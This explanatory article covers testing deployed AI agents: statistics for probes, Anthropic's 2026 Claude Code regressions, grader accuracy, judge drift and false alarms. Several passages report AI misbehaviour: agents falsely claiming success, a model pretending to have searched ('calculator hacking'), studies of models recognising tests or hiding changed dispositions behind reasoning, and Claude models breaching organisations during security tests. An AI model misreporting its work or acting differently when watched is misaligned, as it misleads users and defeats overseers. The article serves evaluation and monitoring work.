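The engineer doesn't have to repeat the whole validation after every change. In Google's view, each test that passes both before and after a change reduces the uncertainty that the change adds. If only the refund policy document has changed, she can repeat only the questions that depend on it. A new model could affect any response, so she should repeat the whole validation.

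Changes that nobody reports are harder to handle, and veterinary scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how countries show that their cattle are free of a disease. They choose a low level of infection, test enough animals that they would likely detect infection at that level, and calculate the probability that the herd is free. For the next period, they lower that probability to allow for new infections, then raise it again if the new tests are clean.

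The refund engineer could do the same. Earlier, ten clean responses raised her confidence in the fix to 95.6%. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that some unseen change brings the fault back at its old rate of 20%. If she stops testing, her confidence falls to about 78% after four weeks. If she sends ten independent probes every week and all come back clean, her confidence settles at about 94% just before each round and about 99% just after.

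The weekly 5% is a guess. Meletis and colleagues say that for rare diseases the chance of a new infection is almost impossible to estimate from data. An operator with a log of past changes and incidents may be able to make a somewhat better estimate. If the log shows that one model update in four has broken something, the engineer should test again on the day of the next update instead of waiting for the weekly round.

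## Do probes meet the system that users meet, and do they change it?

The refund engineer can send enough probes over enough weeks and still miss a fault if customers use the agent under conditions her probes don't reproduce. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026. Customers complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse, but at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced what they described.

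### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic eventually found three overlapping changes, all in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which other companies' programs call the model directly. Someone who sent test prompts through the API could have got clean responses throughout.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7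 April. It had misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality that its tests had detected.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its reasons for editing a file or calling a tool remain available on later turns. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of each recent conversation and delete it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after a long break, the servers have to process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where the first message after an hour's break would use a significant share of the user's allowance.

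Anthropic meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once after such a break, but the software kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The shortened conversations also no longer matched their cached copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

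The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only on internal servers. The other, the display change, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the versions that customers used. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

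On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, along with an instruction to keep responses short. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. It had passed weeks of internal tests. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did, and found that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

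InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found that the agent's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the withdrawal. But the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", doesn't appear in the instruction Anthropic published, so the user may have found a different instruction.

### A fault that no fresh session could show

The caching bug appeared only after a break of more than an hour, so clean responses in fresh sessions were no evidence that it was fixed. If the refund engineer is 70% confident in her fix before testing and her probes can't trigger the fault, she should still be 70% confident after a million clean responses.

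Some customers met the trigger condition every day. Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he wrote about the bug, and he often leaves them for an hour, a day or longer. He estimates he spends more time prompting in these "stale" sessions than in recent ones. For users like him, the bug could have affected more than half of their prompts.

A good probe for this bug would give the agent a task with several decisions and, some turns after the break, check whether it could still give its original reasons for them. Checking only the first turn after the break might not have been enough, because Anthropic intended the software to delete old reasoning at that point. A script can leave 59 sessions idle at once, so the wait needn't slow the work much. If the fault shows in 5% of resumed sessions, testing 59 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, in little more than an hour.

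Nobody can test every trigger condition, but engineers can find many of them in the agent's code. If the code behaves differently after a long break, above a certain conversation length or when a tool fails, they can run probes with and without that condition. Anthropic's engineers, for example, had set the one-hour limit themselves. Reading the code can also reveal the bug directly. When Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

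Some faults depend on a whole sequence of requests. Google warns that a request may fail every time engineers replay all the earlier requests, then pass if they leave some out. If the refund engineer copies only the last message from a customer's complaint, she may miss the cause of the failure, which could be the six messages about luggage or the lunch break that followed them.

Records of real sessions include that history. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, an average of 34 per session. She found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms she described closely match the three causes it identified.

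### Where probes and customers differ

Session age is only one of the differences that can keep a probe away from a fault.

| What differs | How a probe can miss the fault | How to detect or remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The test account has one tidy booking, while customers have cancelled, shared or part-used ones | Build several test accounts that copy the structure of real ones without the personal details |
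| Region | All probes start from one office and reach the same few servers, especially if routing is sticky | Send probes from every region that customers use, and record which server answers |
| Feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) | Staff accounts have experimental features, or lack ones that customers have | Record the flags on each probe, and test the combinations that are commonest among customers |
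| Reasoning setting | The tester uses a slower and more careful setting than customers do | Probe at the default setting and at the others on offer |
| Session age | Every probe opens a new session | Keep old sessions, and resume them after each time limit in the code |
| Memory | A new account has no stored notes, and a reused one has notes from earlier probes | Save accounts with realistic notes, and restore the saved copy before each probe |
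| Prompt length | The probe is a single short question | Put the question into long conversations taken from real use |
| Stored answers | The service replays an old answer without running the agent | Look for identical wording and unusually fast replies, and bypass the store for some probes |

The engineer can look for these gaps by comparing her probes with a week of customers' requests. Suppose 30% of refund questions come late in long conversations, but all of her 300 probes were in new chats and came back clean. They put the failure rate in new chats below 1%, at 95% confidence, but they set no limit on the rate in long conversations. If *w* is the share of requests that her probes don't represent, and *b* is the upper bound for the rest, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

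*w* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Here that is about 31%. Another 10,000 probes in new chats would lower it only to 30%, while 59 clean probes in long conversations would lower it to about 2%.

Feature flags are a particular problem for companies that test on their own staff. Besides soak periods, Anthropic promised that more of its employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code rather than the one it uses to test new features.

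With a prompt cache, the model still writes a new answer each time, but some services also save finished answers and replay them to anyone who asks the same question. If the refund agent does this, 100 identical probes may count as only one trial, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to 95%. Identically worded replies are a good clue that answers are being replayed, because Yagubyan's agents repeated a final reply word for word less than 5% of the time, although short answers at temperature zero may still match. The engineer can usually get a new answer by changing a harmless detail in each probe, such as the travel date, unless the service matches questions by meaning.

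Letting a model reason before it answers can hide a change in its behavior almost completely from a probe. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked each copy 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would decline resources or powers that its task didn't need. When the models reasoned before answering, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice declined about as often as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid about four-fifths of the change.

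Kaplan induced this change deliberately, in a model much smaller than most commercial ones, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But operators adjust this setting, as Anthropic did on 4 March, and clean responses at one setting are poor evidence of how the agent behaves at another.

### Borrowing customers' conversations

A tester can get realistic prompts from past user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on models that were about to replace older ones. They cut off real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and used a grading model to count the misbehaviour.

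They compared the method with a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. They used both to predict whether various kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from real conversations had the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, and predictions from OpenAI's prompts did in seven.

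The largest prediction errors came mainly from the test environment, not the choice of conversations. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but after release the rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the test environment had perfectly matched the live one, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the live version.

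This is a good argument for probing the live agent, where the refund engineer already has the right environment. To make the input realistic, she could replay the start of last week's conversations, with personal details removed, and then ask her refund question. The replay won't match the original exactly, because some bookings will have changed since then. Short questions also may not trigger every part of the agent. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs.

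Outsiders don't have the operator's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and they study public chat data as an alternative. One public collection, WildChat, contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's own recent data.

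### Repairs that fit only the reported question

A fix may work for the reported question but not for other phrasings of it. In January 2026, the Guardian found misleading information about liver tests in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned figures that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. People with abnormal results could have concluded that they were healthy.

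Google removed the summaries for that query and for a similar one about liver function tests. Both searches then showed only excerpts from ordinary results, according to Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health-related AI Overviews*. But the Guardian still got a summary when it searched for "lft reference range" ("lft" stands for liver function test). Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* quotes a Google spokesperson saying the company makes "broad improvements", but concludes from the reworded searches that Google's protections were limited.

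Several hours after the Guardian published its story, TechCrunch tried the reworded searches and none produced a summary. Google may have made a general repair that took time to spread, or it may have blocked the newly published wordings one by one. A tester would have needed unpublished wordings to tell which had happened.

The refund engineer can make the same mistake with one line of instructions. Suppose her line works only when a customer writes "bereavement fare", and only one customer in 20 does. The line will lower a 20% failure rate only to 19%, but a probe that copies the original complaint, which used that phrase, will get a clean response every time.

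To guard against this, a colleague could collect 40 wordings from customers' messages before the repair, give the engineer 20 and keep the rest back. If the first 20 pass and several of the others fail, she has fitted the repair to the wordings she was given. Once she has studied those failures and edited the instructions again, her colleague needs to hold back a new set. Some of the questions should also have a different right answer. A customer who hasn't flown yet may be entitled to the lower fare, so an agent that now refuses everyone would get that question wrong.

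Paraphrases of a question add less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because an agent tends to answer different wordings of one question alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At three times the variance, 180 answers to 30 questions in six wordings each would be about as informative as 60 independent answers.

### Can an agent recognise a test?

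An agent might also respond well to a probe because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations. To distort a routine probe, the agent would have to recognise the test and also act differently because of it. Researchers have much better evidence that models can recognise tests than that they change their behaviour as a result.

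Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, drawn from 61 sources, and asked whether each was a test or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

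Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 models and 746 records, many of them newer. They first looked for the questions that best brought out each model's ability to recognize tests, such as whether an interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. But in a separate check, the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Models that seem to recognize tests may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

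Williams and colleagues found a sharper divide when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of each set of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. It seemed to rely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

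A short refund question from an account with no history looks like somebody trying out the agent, even though it doesn't look like an exam. None of these studies tested such probes, and in all of them the model was told to look for signs of a test, which a refund agent has no particular reason to do. A monitoring program that checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning found mentions of an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on evaluations designed to reveal scheming, but none in four sets of coding and question-answering tests.

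A model may recognize a test without saying so, however. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models they studied. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of this awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention being tested.

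A model that says it suspects a test may still give the same answer. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports experiments on eight open models, using four sets of 500 questions on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. The researchers either inserted a sentence about being evaluated a third of the way into the model's reasoning, or cut such sentences out and had the model continue. Inserting a sentence had almost no effect, and removing them had a small effect. Putting a sentence at the very start had a larger effect, raising noncommittal answers to the political questions by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers infer that models usually settle on an answer before they mention a test.

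These results are limited because the models rarely gave unsafe answers in the first place, which left little room to improve, and because one model, Qwen3-32B, accounted for most of the change on safety questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently, but it studied behaviour in depth in just one model.

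Kaplan's work is closest to what the refund engineer does, because he sent the same probes to models before and after a change. Two judge models rated how much his probes resembled tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. If the models had been hiding the change whenever they recognised a test, the most test-like questions should have shown the least change. Across the 30 questions about resources and powers, he found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question was and how much change it showed.

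Whether the agent recognizes a test is therefore probably a minor worry for someone checking a refund rule. An agent that reads last year's policy will quote last year's rule whether or not it suspects a test. The risk is greater when a probe asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, as in the Reuters tests of Grok.

The engineer can check for a difference by sending her question 100 times on its own and 100 times inside customers' conversations. If the agent fails none of the first group and eight of the second, the isolated probes are missing failures. She still won't know whether the agent recognised the isolated probes as tests or the longer text caused the failures, but in either case she should stop relying on isolated probes.

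### What a probe leaves behind

Asking a live agent about a refund rule is mostly harmless, but asking it to issue the refund may move money, email a customer or release a seat that somebody else then buys. A probe can also affect later probes. If the agent saves a note that it has explained the rule to this account, it may answer the next probe from the note, so 100 clean responses could all depend on the first. If the agent uses the same notes for every customer, a wrong answer to a probe could reach a real customer.

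Probes can also distort the company's statistics. A script that sends a probe every five minutes makes 288 requests a day, while customers ask the refund agent about 333 questions a day. Unless the company separates the two, probes will make up 46% of its recorded traffic. If the agent fails 10% of customers and none of the probes, the recorded failure rate will be 5.4%. If the company later trains the agent on its logs, the agent may get better at answering probes than customers.

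An agent with wide access can do more serious damage. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of sensitive information. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

### Safeguards that make a probe less realistic

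A dedicated test account keeps orders and stored notes away from real customers, but the agent may be able to detect the test. If the booking tool returns the name "Test Customer", that name is in the model's input when it answers. The account may also skip fraud checks, or lack the years of bookings that lead to the agent's errors in real cases. Ordinary names and realistic histories make test accounts more like real ones. Staff can also occasionally ask about their own real bookings.

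The car marketplace tagged its probes with a parameter in the web address. A tag lets a company leave probes out of its statistics and block the emails they would trigger. But any software that reads the tag may handle the probe differently. The router might send tagged requests to a server with little traffic, or the feature-flag system might exclude them from experiments. The operator should keep the tag out of the text that the model reads and let only the last steps, such as payments, emails and statistics, respond to it. The operator can check whether the tag makes a difference by sending a few harmless probes without it. Outsiders usually can't tag their probes, so they should avoid requests that could complete a purchase or contact someone.

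With a simulated tool, the agent can request a refund and get a plausible confirmation without any money moving. At Google, the team that runs the real service often maintains the simulated version too, and ideally releases both together so that they continue to match. But a simple simulation never times out or returns an outdated policy, and those may be the faults the engineer is looking for.

A language model can produce more realistic tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. For each task, a second model compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error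 rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, they had refined the simulator against that same second model, and a newly written probe has no original run for the simulator to draw on.

The refund engineer can make the test more realistic by simulating only the tools that change something. The agent can still search the live policy documents and look up the test booking, so stale documents and timeouts can affect its answers. When it tries to issue a refund, the payment tool checks the request and records it without paying. Because this doesn't test the payment itself, a staff member could occasionally buy a cheap refundable ticket and ask the agent for a refund.

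## Who decides that a response is clean, and how often are they wrong?

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to cancel an order for two tickets, and it replies, "I've cancelled your order, and your refund will arrive within five days." A grader that reads only the reply will mark this response clean. But if the cancellation tool timed out and the agent didn't notice, the customer still has the tickets and no refund is coming. The counts of clean responses so far have all assumed that the grader was right.

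*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this kind of failure "false success". On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly report when they have finished. On another benchmark, the false success rate was 44–52% in most settings but 3% where an independent process could verify what the agent had done.

An agent's false report of success can mislead people too. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a retail agent that had to change all of a customer's pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent got 12 of its 13 tool calls right and said both changes were complete, but it had left one of the orders unmodified. The simulated customer left satisfied, and a human panel scored the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

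### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | How it might grade the refund agent | Failures it tends to pass | Good responses it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply must equal a stored answer | Actions that never happened | Right answers in other words |
| Rule | The reply must contain "before you travel" | Replies that include the phrase and then contradict it | Right answers that avoid the phrase |
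| State check | The order must show as cancelled, with the right sum refunded | Wrong explanations, and changes to records that nobody checks | Permitted solutions that the tester didn't foresee |
| Model judge | A language model compares the conversation with written criteria | Confident false claims | Correct results that look unfamiliar |
| Person | Someone reads the conversation and the records | Errors that a hurried reader overlooks | Answers that follow a policy the reader has forgotten |

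Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, using model judges where the task needs flexibility, and having people check the other graders. In its example of a refund request, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through, while a model judges whether the explanation matches the policy the agent looked up.

Grading by code is fast and repeatable, but it can be too rigid. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

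State checks are the best defence against false success, but they can also be wrong. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that correctly refused to cancel or change a reservation and offered the customer a new booking, as the policy allowed. The benchmark gave the agent credit only because the conversation ended before it could make that booking.

A check can also use the wrong record. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, but a check on the default limit would have passed. For the refund agent, a record that it called the payment tool is weaker evidence than a record of the payment. The engineer should read the booking and payment systems directly,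 allow time for the refund to go through, and compare the whole account before and after in case the agent cancelled something else.

### What grading mistakes do to the count

A grader can pass a failed response or flag a good one. Its catch rate (sensitivity) is the share of failed responses that it flags. Its false-flag rate (one minus specificity) is the share of good responses that it flags.

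Suppose the refund agent fails 0.8% of the time and the grader catches 60% of failures. The engineer then sees failures on only 0.48% of probes, so she needs 623 probes instead of 373 for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the zero-failure formula. Missed failures also raise her upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. After 100 passes, the bound was 2.95% with a perfect grader. With this grader it is 2.95% divided by 0.6, or 4.9%.

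She probably doesn't know the catch rate exactly. If she tested the grader on 20 known failures and it caught 12, the Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so she might need between 480 and 970 probes. The calculation also assumes that the grader misses failures at random. A grader without access to the order record will miss every false claim of cancellation, however many probes she sends.

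Suppose the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good responses. If the fix is perfect, 373 probes should still produce three or four flags, and the chance of getting none is about 2.4%. An engineer who requires zero flags would reject almost every perfect fix. She can avoid this by having someone review the four or so flagged responses and counting only confirmed failures.

Reviewing flagged responses won't find missed failures, because those are among the responses that passed. Searching for them is slow when failures are rare. In the 0.8% example, a person would have to read about 300 passed responses to find one. It is quicker to measure the catch rate on failures the engineer saved before the fix, or on bad responses she writes herself, although invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

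### Estimating the true failure rate

An engineer who knows both error rates can work back from the share of flagged responses to the true failure rate. If *p* is the failure rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the grader will on average flag this share of responses:

*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

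Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates their error rates from responses that people have graded.

If the grader catches 60% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of good responses, and flags 70 out of 1,000 responses before the fix, the corrected failure rate is (0.07 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 10.2%. At that rate, the 102 failures would produce about 61 flags and the 898 good responses about nine, which adds up to the 70 flags observed.

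The correction is much less reliable after a successful fix. If the true rate falls to 0.5%, the engineer should expect about 13 flags per 1,000 responses, three of them real. The count could easily be nine or 17 by chance. Nine flags give a corrected rate of −0.2%, which is impossible, and 17 give 1.2%.

Uncertainty about the false-flag rate makes this worse. If the engineer's 1% estimate comes from the grader flagging two of 200 good responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 13 flags, the corrected failure rate could then be as high as 1.7%, or the grader's mistakes could account for every flag. The range is this wide because the estimate depends on a small difference between two numbers she doesn't know precisely.

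*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four rates came out below zero after correction for the grader's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when *c* − *f* is small, meaning that the grader flags bad responses only slightly more often than good ones.

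When failures are rare, the engineer usually does better by reviewing the flags. If she confirms that three of the 13 flagged responses are failures, or 0.3% of all responses, she can divide that by the grader's 60% catch rate and estimate a failure rate of 0.5%. The false flags no longer affect the estimate, but three failures are still too few to make it precise. She also has to assume that the grader catches the same share of failures after the fix as before. If the fix removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, the grader probably catches a smaller share.

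### How accurate are model judges?

The evidence on agents is mixed and depends heavily on the judge and the task. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts graded 1,302 records of agents doing tasks on websites. When two experts graded the same record, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Each of the 12 model judges was wrong at least 30% of the time when it marked a task successful.

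Some judges accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, but its reasoning included a false claim of success, which the judge repeated. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge counted this as a purchase. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made fewer errors of this kind but recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. One check rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

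The 30% figure doesn't carry over to the refund agent, because it depends on how often the agents failed. If nearly every response is good, nearly every pass will be right, even from a poor judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) retested judges on 292 of these runs, 32% of them successful. Its figures imply that the ordinary language models it used as judges passed at most about 9% of the failed runs but rejected 35–65% of the successful ones. Judges that strict would flag between 130 and 240 of 373 good responses for someone to review. All the judges were poor at spotting side effects, such as an unwanted purchase.

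Newer work also shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the choice of model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students grade 931 records of agents operating Android phones. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then tried six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and switching models within a single method changed its accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Elaborate methods did not consistently beat a simple one that showed the model a sample of screenshots.

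Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods got wrong, and two of the models tended to make opposite mistakes. With GPT-5-mini, the judges had rejected a success in 30 of 48 such runs, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL-72B had passed a failure in 71 of 78. They often accepted half-finished tasks or overlooked a condition, such as a requirement that a car park be the nearest one.

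These accuracy figures come from a set of runs in which about half failed. On an agent that fails 0.8% of the time, a judge that passed everything would be 99.2% accurate but would catch no failures, so the engineer should ask for a judge's catch rate and false-flag rate separately.

Judges can do better on narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge checked phone agents' work against a list of specific criteria and matched human verdicts on 95.7% of those criteria across 100 runs. A second judge model agreed with the first on 96.4% of verdicts about whether a task had succeeded. Only one person graded each run, so we can't compare these rates with how often humans agree with each other. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they can make the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini and Qwen shared 22 of the persistent errors that Wang and colleagues found.

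A judge that is accurate on one question may be less accurate on another. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared two judge models with human labels on the same 100 runs. Each matched the labels 89% of the time for answer quality, but for faithfulness one matched 76% of the time and the other 83%. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

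### A judge that noticed the faults

A good judge helps only if something acts on its verdicts. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used scripted conversations of five to nine customer messages to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic pass-or-fail gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The agent's recurring faults included mishandling a customer's confirmation and losing track of the cart.

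The judge model had flagged many such problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 114 notes about confirmations or the cart, 113 went under brand voice. The gate didn't read the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check.

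Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate flags nothing, no correction can recover the true failure rate. That is right for their gate, which caught effectively none of these defects. But if a grader is known to catch 60% of them, a run of passes still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, as in the earlier example. The refund engineer can find out which case applies to her by feeding a saved false cancellation through the whole process and seeing whether it is marked as a failure.

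Human graders also miss errors. Two people independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations and agreed on 90% of them. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. *GAUGE* reports that a person gave 10 out of 10 to a maths tutor that had got the answer wrong by half, an error that a judge model caught.

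### When the judge changes

A judge is usually a model run by another company, so, like the agent, it can change without notice. Suppose the refund agent fails 10% of the time and the fix does nothing. The judge catches 90% of failures before the fix but only 60% afterward, because its provider has updated it. The measured failure rate falls from 9% to 6%, so the fix appears to have removed a third of the failures. If the update had made the judge stricter, the agent would have seemed to get worse.

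*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on assistants' replies and on summaries. Replacing the judge with another version of Gemini raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the same model stricter instructions lowered them by up to 0.15 for replies and up to 0.23 for summaries.

Li's remedy is to have the current judge grade, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The text of these items never changes, so a change in the agent can't affect their scores. If the judge's scores on them move away from the human grades, the judge must have changed. When scores on the live responses and the fixed set shift at around the same time, Li attributes the shift to the judge, since its verdicts on the live responses are no longer reliable.

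The set has to be fairly large to reveal a subtle change. With 200 items and one regraded for every five live responses, Li detected the new Gemini version in all 60 simulated runs for replies and in 50 of 60 for summaries. With 50 items and one regraded for every 20 live responses, Li detected it in only four of 60 runs for each. Li didn't test the method on records of agents using tools.

The refund engineer can use a simpler version. She saves 50 failures and 50 good responses from before the fix, each with its tool records and a human grade, and has the judge regrade all 100 before every round of probes. In the example above, the old judge would catch about 45 of the failures and the new one about 30. If she also saved the full baseline responses, the new judge can regrade them too, so that one judge grades both sides of the comparison. She should run the same check after editing the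 judge's instructions herself, because an edit that corrects known errors can cause new ones on cases the judge used to handle well (*PromptOps*, 2026).

A fixed set can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* also describes how an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people because users ask about different things or the company changes its policy. The engineer therefore also needs to hand-grade some recent responses, and to correct the grades in the old set whenever the refund rule changes.

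## When do probes report a fault that is not there?

Even with a perfect grader, an engineer who tests an agent every day will eventually get an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose she raises an alarm whenever a day's results differ from the agent's usual failure rate by an amount that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. An unchanged agent then has about a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm each day, and about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of setting off at least one in 30 days.

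### How false alarms add up

The engineer should expect 1.5 false alarms a month, and these may outnumber the real ones. Suppose the agent really breaks on one day in 100, and her test catches the fault on 80% of those days. Over 1,000 days she would get eight true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 14% of her alarms would be real. If she tests ten kinds of question separately every day, the false alarms rise to 15 a month.

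The same thing happens when many people test one agent. If 10,000 customers each ask ten questions of an agent that has always failed 5% of the time, about 115 of them will see three or more failures. Some will probably post publicly that the agent has got worse, and the failures they post will be real.

Google works through a larger example in its chapter on testing. An engineer runs a service's more than 21,000 simple tests before and after a proposed change, then compares the 42,000 results. Google guesses that engineers would complain vehemently if the tests wrongly rejected one good change in ten, but might put up with one in 100. If a single wrong result is enough to reject a change, staying within one in 100 requires each result to be correct with a probability of 0.99^(1/42,000), which is over 99.9999%. That allows about one mistake in four million runs.

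No test of an agent comes close to this, because the agent itself varies. With a set of 200 refund questions, each asked once, every result would have to be right 99.995% of the time to keep false alarms to one run in 100. The refund engineer therefore has to compare failure rates instead of treating each failed question as an alarm.

Her simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by 30 lowers the chance of a false alarm in a month to about 5%, but real faults then have to be larger before she notices them. For a coding agent that solves about 55% of its tasks and attempts 50 a day, a day's result has to differ from the usual rate by about 14 percentage points to raise an alarm at the 5% level, and by about 22 at the stricter level. A real drop of 14 points would raise an alarm on about half of all days at the 5% level, and on about one day in eight at the stricter level.

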